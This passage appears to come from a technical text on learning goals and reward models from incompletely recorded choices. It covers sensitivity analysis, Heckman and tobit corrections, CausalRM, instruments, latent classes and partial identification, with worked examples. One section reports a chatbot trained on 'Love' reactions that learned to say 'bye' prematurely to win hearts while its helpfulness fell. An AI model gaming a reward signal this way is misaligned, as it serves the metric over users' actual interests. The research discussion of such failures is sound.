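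A high matching rate doesn't show that the doctors were right either. The intensive care data contain about 100,000 steps, or roughly 59 per admission. With 30 kernels and four actions, the method fits 120 coefficients to each admission. The penalties keep most of these small, but the method still has a lot of freedom. It matched about 90% of actions even when the record contained only the time. Benac and colleagues compare their results favourably with the 50 to 60% that earlier methods matched on the same task, but those methods didn't fit separate coefficients to each admission. The fairer comparison is with their own ordinary IRL, which matched 63%.

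None of the cancer runs gave the learner the complete record, so it is unclear what size the method would report with nothing missing, and some of the 0.54 could come from imperfect fitting. Benac and colleagues used one set of demonstrations per experiment and give no error bars, so small differences such as 1.2 against 1.1 are hard to interpret.

A small size doesn't mean the inferred goals are right. Suppose the hospital starts recording age. In phase one, the learner will infer the false age preference described earlier, and phase two will keep it. Because age helps predict the choices, the average size falls from 1.86 to 1.69, which makes the record appear more complete even though the doctors never had that preference.

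### How much would overturn one weight

Economists and statisticians have long used sensitivity analysis to ask how strong an omitted variable would have to be to explain away a regression coefficient. The method doesn't assume that anyone chose well. A large answer is reassuring because only a strong hidden variable could overturn the result, whereas in minimum-perturbation IRL a large answer is a warning about the data.

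Altonji, Elder and Taber (2005), in *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables*, studied whether Catholic high schools in the United States improve their pupils' prospects. Pupils at these schools were more likely to graduate, but their families also differed from other families. Altonji and colleagues used the recorded differences as a guide to the unrecorded ones. They calculated that to explain the whole effect, selection on unrecorded characteristics would have to be 3.55 times as strong as selection on recorded ones for graduation, and 1.43 times as strong for college attendance. They considered both unlikely.

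The comparison assumes that the recorded variables are a random selection from all the relevant ones and that no single variable dominates. Altonji and colleagues thought that hidden selection was probably weaker than this assumption implies in their case. It could well be stronger for someone inferring goals. If doctors leave out exactly the reasons that are awkward to write down, the recorded reasons are a poor guide to the rest.

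Many researchers use a simpler check, which is to add control variables and see whether the coefficient moves. Oster (2016), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, shows that this can mislead, because a coefficient may stay put simply because the controls are uninformative. The movement has to be compared with the change in R², the share of variation in the outcome that the regression explains. As an approximation, the adjusted coefficient is

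β* ≈ β̃ − δ(β̊ − β̃)(R_max − R̃) / (R̃ − R̊),

where β̊ and R̊ are the coefficient and R² without controls, and β̃ and R̃ are the same with controls. R_max is the R² that the regression would have if it included the hidden variables too, and δ is the strength of hidden selection relative to recorded selection.

Suppose controls reduce a coefficient from 1.0 to 0.8 and raise R² to 0.30. Oster suggests setting R_max to 1.3 times this R², which gives 0.39. She chose the multiplier so that at least 90% of results from a sample of randomised studies would survive the adjustment. With δ equal to 1, the same fall in the coefficient gives an adjusted value of 0.71 if R² was 0.10 without the controls, but −0.10 if it was 0.28. About 45% of the non-randomised results that Oster collected from leading economics journals survived this adjustment.

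Researchers often report the δ that would bring the coefficient to exactly zero, and treat a value above 1 as reassuring. Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, show that a much smaller δ can reverse the sign, because the adjusted coefficient can jump across zero without touching it. In a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, the coefficient reached zero at a δ of −32, but a negative effect became possible at only 0.586. They prove that the δ needed to reverse the sign never exceeds 1 unless the researcher also limits how large the bias can be. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods of this kind can give the wrong answer when the hidden variables are correlated with the controls.

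### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure a hidden variable's strength by how much variation it explains. Applied to choices, the robustness value is the share of the remaining variation that a hidden reason would have to explain, in both the recorded feature and the choice, to reduce the feature's coefficient to zero. ("Remaining" means after accounting for the other recorded features and, for the choice, after accounting for the feature itself as well.) A learner can calculate it from an ordinary regression table. Let t be the coefficient divided by its standard error, and let df be the degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. Then

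f = |t| / √df and RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

For t = 4 with 400 degrees of freedom, f is 4/20, or 0.2. The robustness value is ½(√0.1616 − 0.04), or about 18%. A hidden reason that explained 18% of the remaining variation in both the feature and the choice would cancel the coefficient, and one that explained less than 18% of each could not. By the formula in Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett's *sensemakr*, explaining about 9.7% of each would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant at the usual 5% level.

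An estimate can have a high t-value and still be sensitive to hidden reasons. With t = 4 and 40,000 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is only 2%, because the feature explains very little of the choice. The t-value is high only because the sample is large.

The robustness value can also look reassuring when the coefficient is entirely false. For the doctors' false age preference, a linear regression of treatment on age gives a t-value of 8.6 and a robustness value of 24%, yet recording blood pressure would reduce the coefficient to exactly zero. Blood pressure has this effect even though it explains only 12% of the variation in age, half the robustness value, because it explains 54% of the remaining variation in treatment.

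This is likely to be common when inferring goals, because hidden reasons can strongly influence choices. Cinelli and Hazlett's second statistic may therefore be more useful. It gives the share of the feature's variation that a hidden reason would need to explain if it also explained all the remaining variation in the choice. This share is 6.9% for age, and 3.8% for t = 4 with 400 degrees of freedom.

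Whether such a hidden reason exists is a matter of judgement. Cinelli and Hazlett reject any universal threshold, since a robustness value of 15% offers little reassurance in a poorly controlled study. Comparing the hidden reason with a strong recorded one can help. In their study of refugees from Darfur, people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 measuring favourable attitudes to peace. A hidden variable related to injury and attitudes as strongly as gender was would reduce the difference to 0.08, and one three times as strong would reduce it to 0.03. The comparison needs a correction, which their software includes, because omitting a variable also distorts the apparent strength of recorded variables.

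These calculations are exact for linear regression, but a preference weight is usually a log-odds coefficient, and Cinelli and Hazlett leave non-linear models to future research. A learner can still regress the choice on the recorded features and calculate how strong a hidden reason would have to be to remove a difference in choice probabilities. That would test whether the doctors' apparent response to age could be false, but it would not give the correct preference weight because it doesn't correct for shrinkage in the noisy-choice rule.

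## Statistical corrections and what they assume

A statistical correction is meant to improve an estimate, whereas a learner uses sensitivity analysis only to find how strong a hidden reason would have to be to overturn it. Several recording habits can produce exactly the same record, so any correction needs an assumption from outside the record about why items are missing. If that assumption is wrong, the correction can make the estimate worse.

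### Values cut off at a limit

In 1958 the economist James Tobin studied household spending on durable goods such as cars. Many households spent nothing, and none could spend less. Drug doses follow the same pattern. Suppose the dose a doctor would ideally give is y* = xβ + u, where x lists the patient's features, β holds the weight the doctor puts on each feature, and u is a normally distributed term with standard deviation σ. The chart records only the dose actually given, y = max(0, y*), which is zero whenever y* is negative.

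In Tobin's model, now called the tobit, a patient with a positive dose y contributes φ((y − xβ)/σ)/σ to the likelihood, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. A patient with no dose contributes Φ(−xβ/σ), the probability that the ideal dose was zero or less, where Φ is the area under that curve to the left of a point. The learner chooses the β and σ that make the whole record most probable.

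An ordinary regression would treat each zero as the dose the doctor ideally wanted, so it would underestimate the weights. Among similar patients, the average charted dose changes with a feature at a rate of βΦ(xβ/σ). If half of these patients get no drug, Φ(xβ/σ) is 0.5, and the doctors appear to respond to the feature half as strongly as they actually do.

The tobit model assumes that zeros and positive doses come from the same decision, and that u is normally distributed with the same spread for everyone. It fails if some patients get nothing because they are allergic to the drug. The model would treat their zeros as evidence that the doctors wanted a very low dose, which would distort the weights on any feature that is more common among these patients.

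### Heckman's two steps

James Heckman's 1979 method deals with values that are missing because of a separate process. Suppose a company asks chatbot users to rate their satisfaction out of 100, and unhappy users are more likely to answer. A user answers if w + v is above zero, where w combines all the recorded factors that affect how likely the user is to answer, and v is an unrecorded inclination to answer. Heckman assumed that v and the unrecorded part of satisfaction are jointly normal.

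In the first step, the learner estimates w for each user from who answered and who didn't, using the formula P(answer) = Φ(w). In the second, it regresses the scores it has on the features that affect satisfaction, plus a correction term,

λ(w) = φ(w)/Φ(w).

This term is the average of v among users who answer. It is 0.80 at w = 0, where half the users answer, and shrinks towards zero as w rises and almost everybody answers. Its coefficient in the regression measures how strongly the inclination to answer is related to satisfaction.

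For the method to work well, the learner needs a variable that affects whether people answer but doesn't directly affect their satisfaction, such as a reminder sent to randomly chosen users. Suppose true satisfaction averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and its correlation with v is −0.5.

| Users | Share who answer | λ(w) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 50% | 0.80 | 66.0 |
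| Reminder | 84% | 0.29 | 68.6 |
| Everyone, by the model | 100% | 0 | 70.0 |

The average falls by 5 points for each unit of λ. Extending that line to λ = 0 gives 70, the correct answer.

Without the reminder, or something like it, the learner has to rely on the curvature of λ to separate a feature's effect on satisfaction from its effect on answering. But a straight line accounts for about 99% of the variation in λ between w = −1 and w = 1, where response rates run from 16% to 84%. With so little curvature, a small error in the model can change the estimates a great deal.

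Even with the reminder, the method can fail, because 16% of the users who got one still didn't answer. The model assumes a normal curve, which implies that these people's satisfaction averages 78. If they had actually given up on the chatbot in disgust, and their true average was 40, the scores in the table would be the same. The model would still estimate 70, but the true overall average would be 64, which is closer to the uncorrected 66.

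According to Molinari, assumptions about distributions and functional forms are less credible than those based on economic theory or knowledge of how the data arose, because researchers often adopt them for convenience or to get a precise answer. Heckman's two steps are also designed for quantities such as scores and doses. Adding λ to the noisy-choice rule doesn't generally give the right preference weights, so economists who study yes-or-no choices usually fit the choice and the recording process together, with normally distributed shocks in both.

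### Weighting by the recording rate

Weighting does not assume a normal distribution. If a hospital charts blood pressure for 80% of patients on Treatment A and 20% of those on Treatment B, each charted patient on A counts as 1.25 patients and each one on B counts as 5. In the earlier example, where recording depended only on treatment, the learner had charts for patients with low pressure (180 on A and 5 on B) and for patients whose pressure was not low (60 on A and 135 on B). Weighting changes these counts to 225, 25, 75 and 675, which are the true numbers.

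In general, let y be a value that the learner sees only for some cases, R an indicator that is 1 when it sees the value, and p the estimated recording rate given the other recorded features. The weighted estimate of the average of y over N cases is

(1/N) Σ R y / p.

In training a reward model, y can be the model's error on each rating, so that weighting recovers the average error over all cases.

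Doubly robust methods add a prediction m of each value, based on the recorded features. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, set out the formula for film ratings and similar data:

(1/N) Σ [m + R(y − m)/p].

The learner predicts a value for every case, then corrects the predictions using the cases it can see. If the true recording rate is p₀, the expected error for a case is (p₀/p − 1)(y − m), where p is the recording rate the learner assumes, y is the true value and m is the prediction. The estimate is right on average if either the recording rates or the predictions are right. If both are slightly wrong, the error is the product of two small numbers.

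These corrections assume that whether a case is recorded depends only on features the learner can see, a condition Rubin called "missing at random". Every kind of case must also have some chance of being recorded, and in practice that chance can't be too small. If one user in a thousand leaves a rating, each rating gets a weight of about 1,000, including any entered by mistake.

### When satisfaction decides who rates

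Chatbot ratings often break the assumption. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied, but 2% of satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 6% of dissatisfied users. Satisfaction is 80% among the half of users who ask for help with code and 40% among the half who want conversation.

| Use | Users | Satisfied users | Positive ratings | Negative ratings | Apparent approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80 | 60 | 57% |
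| Conversation | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 180 | 18% |
| All | 10,000 | 6,000 | 120 | 240 | 33% |

The raw ratings give an approval estimate of 33%. Conversations attract more ratings than code, so a learner that weights by type of use gives conversations less weight. This raises the estimate to 38%, the plain average of 57% for code and 18% for conversations. A doubly robust method does no better, because its predictions for users who didn't rate are also based on the users who did.

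The correct weights are 50 for a positive rating and 16.7 for a negative one. Calculating them requires knowing how often satisfied users rate, which requires knowing how many of the silent users were satisfied.

A reward model trained on these ratings might still be useful. The odds of approval are too low by a factor of three for both code and conversation, so the difference between them in log-odds is correct. As with the doctors, when the chance of recording a choice depends only on the choice itself, the intercept shifts but the weights don't change. A developer comparing two answers doesn't need the intercept.

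But people probably don't rate every kind of answer equally often. A user who accepts a chatbot's good reason for refusing a request will seldom bother to give the refusal a good rating. If satisfied users rated 0.2% of refusals instead of 2%, while dissatisfied users still rated 6%, the reward model would underestimate the value of refusals by a further ln 10, or 2.3 in log-odds. A chatbot trained on it would learn to refuse less often than its users want.

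### CausalRM

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a way to train reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes instead of paid annotators' judgements. It addresses two problems with this feedback: users sometimes make errors when giving it, and they tend to give it on responses they feel strongly about.

For the errors, CausalRM changes the training loss to allow for a model of how mistakes arise. Li and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CausalRM, derive such a loss for recommender systems. Let a be the probability that a user who likes something records a dislike, and b the probability that a user who dislikes something records a like. If L(1) and L(0) are the model's losses when the true label is a like or a dislike, the learner replaces the loss for a recorded like with

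[(1 − b) L(1) − a L(0)] / (1 − a − b),

and uses the mirror image for a recorded dislike. Averaged over the errors, the new loss equals the loss the learner would have had with the true labels.

The learner usually has to estimate a and b. Li and colleagues assume that at least one case in the data is certain to be liked and at least one is certain to be disliked. The highest rate of recorded likes must then be 1 − a, and the lowest must be b. For example, if the rates run from 10% to 95%, then a is 5% and b is 10%. A recorded rate of 61% then implies a true rate of (0.61 − 0.10)/0.85, or 60%. This fails if no answer pleases everybody. If the best answer satisfies 90% of people, the learner will mistake the other 10%'s dislikes for errors.

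To correct for the uneven feedback, CausalRM weights each rating by the inverse of the probability that a user gives feedback on that response. In experiments with several language models and datasets, Wang, Pan and colleagues report improvements of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of whether a chatbot handles harmful requests safely.

Those are large gains, but the weights are meant to correct for how strongly people feel, and they can do that only to the extent that the response predicts it. Strength of feeling also depends on the person. Two users can get the same answer, and the annoyed one may be three times as likely to rate it. If the weight depends only on the response, both ratings get the same weight, and the bias in the table above remains.

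### Training on Love reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users can add. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. They trained the model on a million examples and labelled every message without a heart as 0.

Raising the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10% multiplied the odds of a heart by about 111 for every kind of message, so it changed only the intercept and does not distort comparisons between responses. Labeling messages without hearts as 0 is more serious, because it treats satisfied users who didn't react and angry users alike.

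The reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals because users rarely react warmly to being refused. Han and colleagues tried to filter out these examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they kept the data and used a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

The model predicted Love reactions (hearts) very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the chatbot trained hardest on this reward received 28% more hearts than the baseline. But its score on a separate measure of helpfulness fell by 16%, and it said "bye" in 2.8% of messages, up from 0.72%, sometimes to people who hadn't finished talking. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one.

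Weighting by content wouldn't have been straightforward here. A heart shows that a user was pleased, but a missing heart could mean that the user was displeased or just never reacts, so the learner has no confirmed cases of dissatisfaction to weight.

### Instruments

When satisfaction itself affects who rates, the learner needs a further variable to make progress. An instrument changes whether a value gets recorded without being related to the value. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the identity of the official who handles a case. A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if an officer approves it, and some officers approve more loans than others. They list three conditions:

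- Officers must differ in how often they approve loans to similar applicants.
- The assignment of officers must be unrelated to the applicants' hidden characteristics, as it would be if the bank assigned them by lottery.
- The officer must affect what is recorded only through the decision to approve or refuse.

In the chatbot example, a randomly sent reminder meets the same conditions. The learner compares users with and without a reminder, and estimates the share who are satisfied as

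(increase in positive ratings) / (increase in all ratings),

with both increases measured per user. The table applies this to 10,000 users in each group, of whom 60% are satisfied.

| Group | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Positive ratings | All ratings | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 2% | 6% | 120 | 360 | – |
| Reminder adds 10 points to both rates | 12% | 16% | 720 | 1,360 | 600/1,000 = 60% |
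| Reminder triples both rates | 6% | 18% | 360 | 1,080 | 240/720 = 33% |

The reminder is a valid instrument in both cases, but the estimate is right in only one. The formula assumes that the extra ratings come from a typical mix of users. That is true if the reminder raises the rating rate by the same number of percentage points for satisfied and dissatisfied users. If it triples both rates, it brings in three times as many dissatisfied users as their share of all users would predict, and the estimate is no better than one that ignores the users who didn't rate.

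Chen, Li and Mao prove more generally that the formula is correct if and only if the instrument's effect on recording is uncorrelated with the hidden part of the outcome. This holds, for instance, when all officers respond to what they privately know about applicants in the same additive way. Chen, Li and Mao consider the condition often implausible, and without it the learner can find only a range of answers. Heckman's method uses the same kind of variable, but instead of this condition it assumes that the hidden factors follow a normal distribution.

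They also tested their methods on 10,459 home loans whose outcomes were all known. They simulated ten officers who acted partly on a hidden variable, and concealed the outcomes of the loans these officers refused. Weighting by the recorded features predicted repayment about as well as making no correction. The methods that used the officers as an instrument did better, especially when the hidden variable had a strong influence. The version based on ranges outperformed the exact formula even when the condition for an exact answer held, perhaps because the formula divides by a quantity that is hard to estimate. When demonstrations are sequences of actions, earlier events can sometimes serve as instruments.

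### Shadow variables

A shadow variable, by contrast, is related to the missing value but has no influence on whether the value is recorded. *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (2024) gives the example of a survey in which some people don't report how much they drink. Long-term drinking is a major cause of alcoholic hepatitis, and laboratory tests show who has the disease, whether or not they report their drinking. The method assumes that, among people who drink the same amount and are alike in other recorded respects, those with hepatitis are as likely to report their drinking as those without it. Confusingly, some researchers call a shadow variable a "nonresponse instrument".

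For the chatbot, the shadow variable could be whether a user returns the next day, which the company can see for everyone. Suppose 80% of the satisfied users who left a rating came back, compared with 30% of the dissatisfied ones. If returning has no connection with rating once we know whether a user is satisfied, these figures also apply to the silent users. Overall, 60% of users came back. Writing q for the share who are satisfied,

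0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.6, so q = 0.6.

The learner recovers the true figure even though satisfaction affects who rates.

This assumption may be wrong, though, because keen users may both return more and rate more. If returning users are twice as likely to rate as equally satisfied users who don't return, the return rates among raters will be 89% and 46%. The learner will then estimate that only 32% of users are satisfied, slightly worse than the uncorrected 33%.

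The same idea can help when a reason is hidden. In an earlier example, three hospitals had identical charts but differed in how many patients without a reading had low pressure. Suppose a machine also records lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and that lactate is high in 80% of patients with low pressure and 20% of the others. The expected number of patients with high lactate but no pressure reading would then differ between the hospitals.

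| Recording depends on | High lactate among the 105 on A | High lactate among the 560 on B |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and pressure | 48 | 124 |
| Treatment alone | 79 | 124 |
| Pressure alone | 47 | 113 |

With enough patients, the learner could tell the hospitals apart and estimate the doctors' true goals. But if doctors are more likely to chart the pressure after seeing a worrying lactate result, lactate is no longer a shadow variable.

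A shadow variable also has to vary enough for the type of missing value. According to *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015), a yes-or-no shadow variable is enough when the missing value is also yes or no. When the missing value is continuous, the shadow variable must be continuous too, and further conditions must hold.

### Drawing the assumptions

It can be hard to tell whether a set of assumptions is enough to recover a particular quantity. In *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, Mohan and Pearl (2018) draw the assumptions as a missingness graph. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first influences the second. Each variable with missing values also has a point R, which represents whether its value is recorded. The arrows into R represent the reasons values are missing.

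In one example, a school measures pupils' age, gender and obesity, and a variable R marks whether a pupil's obesity value is missing. If pupils lose their questionnaires by accident, no arrow leads into R. If teenagers of a certain age refuse to report their weight, an arrow runs from age to R. If obese pupils are embarrassed to report it, an arrow runs from obesity to R. These three graphs correspond to Rubin's three cases, which are missing completely at random, missing at random and missing not at random.

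A quantity is recoverable if some method would find its true value given unlimited data and the assumptions in the graph. If it isn't recoverable, no algorithm can reliably estimate it. In the case where age explains the refusals, recorded and unrecorded pupils of the same age are alike, so

P(gender, obesity, age) = P(gender, obesity | age, R = 1) × P(age).

The learner can calculate everything on the right from the record. (R is 1 here when the value is recorded, which reverses Mohan and Pearl's convention.)

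Whether the learner can recover a quantity depends on the quantity as well as the graph. If a hospital's charting depends only on blood pressure, the only arrow into R comes from pressure, and the learner can recover the doctors' goals by dropping the patients without a reading, as in the earlier example. It can't recover the share of patients with low pressure without assumptions beyond the graph, though it may not need to. If a second arrow runs from treatment to R, the learner can't recover the doctors' goals without such assumptions either.

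Working this out by hand is difficult for a large graph. *Recoverability of Joint Distribution from Missing Data* (2016) gives an algorithm for it that works even when the graph includes variables that nobody recorded. Mohan and Pearl also show that some graphs have implications that the learner can test against the record.

A graph makes the assumptions explicit, but they can still be false, and the most important ones are the arrows left out. In the hospital where charting depends on both treatment and pressure, a learner that drew only the arrow from treatment to charting would conclude that everything was recoverable. It would follow the correct procedure for that graph and get both reward gaps wrong, as it did earlier when it filled in the missing readings.

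### Latent classes

Some hidden reasons are specific to a person and stay the same across choices. For example, one rater may always want short answers and another thorough ones. A latent-class model assumes that the demonstrators fall into K groups, each with its own reward function, and that the record doesn't include who belongs to which group. The learner usually fits the model by expectation-maximisation, which starts from a guess and refines it repeatedly.

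In the expectation step, the learner calculates the probability that person i belongs to class k, given that person's choices c₁, c₂ and so on:

q(i, k) = π_k P_k(c₁) P_k(c₂) … / Σ_j π_j P_j(c₁) P_j(c₂) …

Here π_k is the estimated share of people in class k, and P_k(c) is the probability that someone in that class makes choice c. In the maximisation step, the learner sets each π_k to the average of q(i, k) over all people, and refits each class's reward function with every person's choices weighted by q(i, k). It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing appreciably. Each round's estimates fit the record at least as well as the last round's, but they can settle on a solution that isn't the best, so learners often try several starting guesses.

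Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a quarter of doctors give A to 90% of their patients and the rest give it to 10%. If a doctor has made only one decision and chose A, the probability that the doctor belongs to the first group is 75%. If the doctor has made five decisions and chose A in four of them, the probability is 99.6%.

That calculation assumes the groups are known. To discover them, the learner needs several choices from each doctor. With one choice each, it sees only that 30% of choices were A, which would also be true if every doctor gave A 30% of the time. Two choices each are enough to show that the doctors differ.

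| Two choices by the same doctor | Two groups of doctors | All doctors alike |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 21% | 9% |
| One of each | 18% | 42% |
| Both B | 61% | 49% |

But two choices per doctor don't determine what the groups are like. If about 20% of doctors always gave A and the rest gave it 13% of the time, the percentages would be the same as in the middle column. Three choices per doctor would distinguish these possibilities. In general, the learner needs 2K − 1 comparable yes-or-no choices per person to identify K classes, because it must estimate K probabilities and K − 1 shares.

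The learner also has to group the choices correctly. If the hidden reason is a patient's blood pressure, several decisions about that patient might reveal it, provided the pressure stays much the same, but one doctor's decisions about different patients won't. The classes come without labels, so the learner may find a class in which A is common but need other evidence to decide whether those cases share a medical problem or a doctor with unusual preferences.

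Datasets of chatbot comparisons often lack repeated choices by the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that comparisons of two answers can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. A ranking of three answers provides some of this repetition because it contains three comparisons by the same person. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) credits work on this question to Chidambaram and colleagues (2025).

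Choosing the number of classes is also difficult. More classes always fit the record at least as well, but they leave fewer people in each class to learn from. In an experiment in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), each simulated user compared several pairs of answers. A model with two classes did better than one reward model for everybody, but performance got worse with three or five. This may be because each class had too little data, or because the fitting process settled on a poor solution.

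Sometimes the learner has to add an assumption to get any answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) divides users into attentive and casual ones, and estimates both how attentive each user is and how often one chatbot's answers are really better than another's. Users' choices alone may not be enough to estimate both, since a near-even split could come from casual users or from equally good answers. The method therefore penalises implausible estimates. For example, if the second chatbot is already known to be not much worse than the first, the method can penalise any estimate in which the first chatbot's answers are better more than 70% of the time.

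*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses latent classes to interpret missing feedback. Several of the researchers behind CausalRM developed its method, ImplicitRM, which learns from whether users copy an answer. It assumes that users copy an answer only if they are both satisfied with it and inclined to act. Users can be satisfied or not, and inclined to act or not, so there are four classes. An answer that nobody copied could belong to any class except the one where the user is both.

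If s is the estimated chance that a user is satisfied with an answer and t is the estimated chance that the user is inclined to act, the probability that an uncopied answer satisfied its user is s(1 − t)/(1 − st). When s is 0.6 and t is 0.5, this probability is 43%. ImplicitRM calculates these probabilities, uses them to update its estimates of s and t, and repeats.

The method assumes that satisfaction and the inclination to act are unrelated for a given answer. Even if they are, the record contains only the rate of copying, which is the probability that a user is satisfied times the probability that a user is inclined to act. If users copy an answer 30% of the time, perhaps 60% are satisfied and half of them act, or perhaps 50% are satisfied and 60% of them act. Swapping the two estimates for every answer would fit the record equally well. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their training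 objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that they are.

In experiments on three datasets, ImplicitRM predicted true preferences better than all the alternatives. On one of these, HelpSteer, it explained 31% of the variation, compared with 12% for a model that counted every uncopied answer as a dislike and 6% for one that added inverse weights to the same labels. But the users were simulated, and satisfied users were equally likely to copy every kind of answer. The simulation therefore left out the main problem ImplicitRM is meant to solve, which is that people copy a good factual answer far more often than a good conversational one. The simulated users' inclination to act also depended on whether they were satisfied, contrary to the method's assumption, but this did not affect the recorded data because dissatisfied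 users never copy anything.

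## Ranges of possible goals when the chooser's information is unknown

A statistical correction produces a single answer only because the learner assumes something the data can't confirm. The learner can instead assume less and report every goal still compatible with the data, which economists call partial identification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) defines a quantity as partially identified when the data and assumptions rule out some of its possible values but leave more than one. The remaining values are called the identified set. Collecting more data of the same kind won't shrink this set, because its definition already supposes unlimited data.

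### Bounds that assume nothing about the gaps

Manski began this line of work in 1989 with the problem of missing outcomes. In the example that Molinari retells, a researcher wants to know what share of homeless people have a home six months later, but can trace only some of them. The share is

P(home) = P(home | traced) P(traced) + P(home | not traced) P(not traced).

The researcher can estimate everything here except P(home | not traced), which could be anything from 0 to 1. Substituting 0 and 1 gives Manski's worst-case bounds. If the researcher traces 80% of people and half of those traced have homes, the overall share with homes is between 40% and 60%. The width of the range always equals the share of people not traced.

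The same reasoning applies to goals. In the earlier example of a hospital where charting depended on both treatment and blood pressure, 665 of the 1,000 patients had no reading. If the learner assumes nothing about those patients, the reward for A minus the reward for B could be anywhere from −1.1 to +4.0 for patients with low pressure, and from −3.8 to −0.1 for the rest. The learner can therefore tell that the doctors favour B when pressure isn't low, but can't tell which treatment they favour when it is.

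Molinari recommends starting from the data alone, then adding assumptions and reporting how each one changes the range. Suppose the learner finds from an outside count that 250 of the patients had low pressure. The ranges narrow to between +0.9 and +3.9 for patients with low pressure and between −2.5 and −1.7 for the rest. The learner now knows that the doctors favour A for patients with low pressure, without assuming anything about why readings are missing.

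### Which goals could some information justify?

Those bounds rely on some readings being in the chart. If the hospital never records blood pressure, or if the doctors had only clues to it, the learner doesn't know what information the doctors acted on. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, worked out every outcome that can arise in a game when players may see extra signals. Gualdani and Sinha (2023), in *Identification in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, apply this result to one person choosing alone. A goal stays in the identified set if some pattern of private information would make the observed choices optimal for a person with that goal.

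Nobody could check every possible pattern of information, but the learner only has to check two conditions:

- The chosen option must be the best one given what its choice implies. Among patients on A, for example, low pressure must be common enough to make A the better treatment for that group as a whole. Gualdani and Sinha call this obedience.
- Beliefs must average to the prior, which is the probability of low pressure before the doctor learns anything about a particular patient. If 25% of patients have low pressure, the doctors' estimates must average 25% across all patients. This is consistency.

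These conditions are enough because, as with the bail judges, a reliable tip to choose A or B can replace everything the doctors knew. Different doctors can also have different clues, since averaging over the doctors preserves both conditions.

In symbols, let P(y, v) be the unknown share of cases in which the true situation is v and the person chooses y, and let u(y, v) be the reward for that choice. The learner looks for shares that satisfy

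Σ_y P(y, v) = P(v) for every situation v (consistency), and

Σ_v P(y, v) [u(y, v) − u(y′, v)] ≥ 0 for every choice y and alternative y′ (obedience),

and that also reproduce how often people made each choice. A solution is a one-player Bayes correlated equilibrium. For any given goal u, all the conditions are linear in the unknown shares, so standard linear programming software can determine whether a solution exists. The learner repeats this for each candidate goal and keeps those that pass. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) extends the test to sequences of actions.

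### A worked range for one goal

Suppose a doctor gives Treatment A when the probability of low pressure is at least c, a threshold like the earlier one for heart attacks. The loss is c for giving A to a patient without low pressure and 1 − c for withholding it from a patient with low pressure. The learner knows that 25% of patients have low pressure and that 30% receive A, but not which patients are in either group.

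Let h be the share of patients on A who have low pressure, and k the share of patients on B who do. Consistency requires 0.3h + 0.7k = 0.25, and obedience requires k ≤ c ≤ h. The gap between k and h is widest when every patient with low pressure gets A. Then h is 250/300, or 0.83, and k is 0, so any c from 0 to 0.83 fits.

A threshold of 0.6 is possible because the doctor's clues could lead to A for 200 patients with low pressure and 100 without. Low pressure would then have a probability of 0.67 among patients on A and 0.07 among those on B, so a doctor with that threshold would make exactly these choices. A threshold of 0.9 can be ruled out because at least 270 of the 300 patients on A would need to have low pressure, and the hospital has only 250 such patients.

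This range is too wide to show which error the doctor considers worse. At a threshold of 0.83, the doctor considers giving A needlessly five times as bad as withholding it from someone who needs it, while at 0 the doctor sees no harm in giving it needlessly. Finding this range also requires knowing the prior, which is how common low pressure is. If the learner didn't know it, the prior might be 30%, and a doctor who gave A to exactly the patients with low pressure could have any threshold. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2024) works out which combinations of goal, prior and choice frequencies are consistent with each other when the analyst has only totals like these.

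The range narrows if somebody later matches the choices to the patients' true pressures. Suppose the doctor gave A to 90% of patients with low pressure and 10% of the others. Then h is 225/300, or 0.75, and k is 25/700, or 0.036, so c must lie between 0.036 and 0.75. Under the noisy-choice rule, the same counts gave reward gaps of +2.2 and −2.2, which imply that c is exactly 0.5. But that result assumed that the doctor knew each patient's pressure and that the lapses were random. If the lapses came from incomplete information instead, c could be anywhere in the range.

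The table compares this approach with two common assumptions about what the doctor knew.

| What the learner assumes the doctor knew | c from totals only | c when choices are matched to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from nothing to everything | 0 to 0.83 | 0.036 to 0.75 |
| Only that 25% of patients have low pressure | 0.25 | No value fits |
| Every patient's pressure | No value above 0 fits | No value fits |

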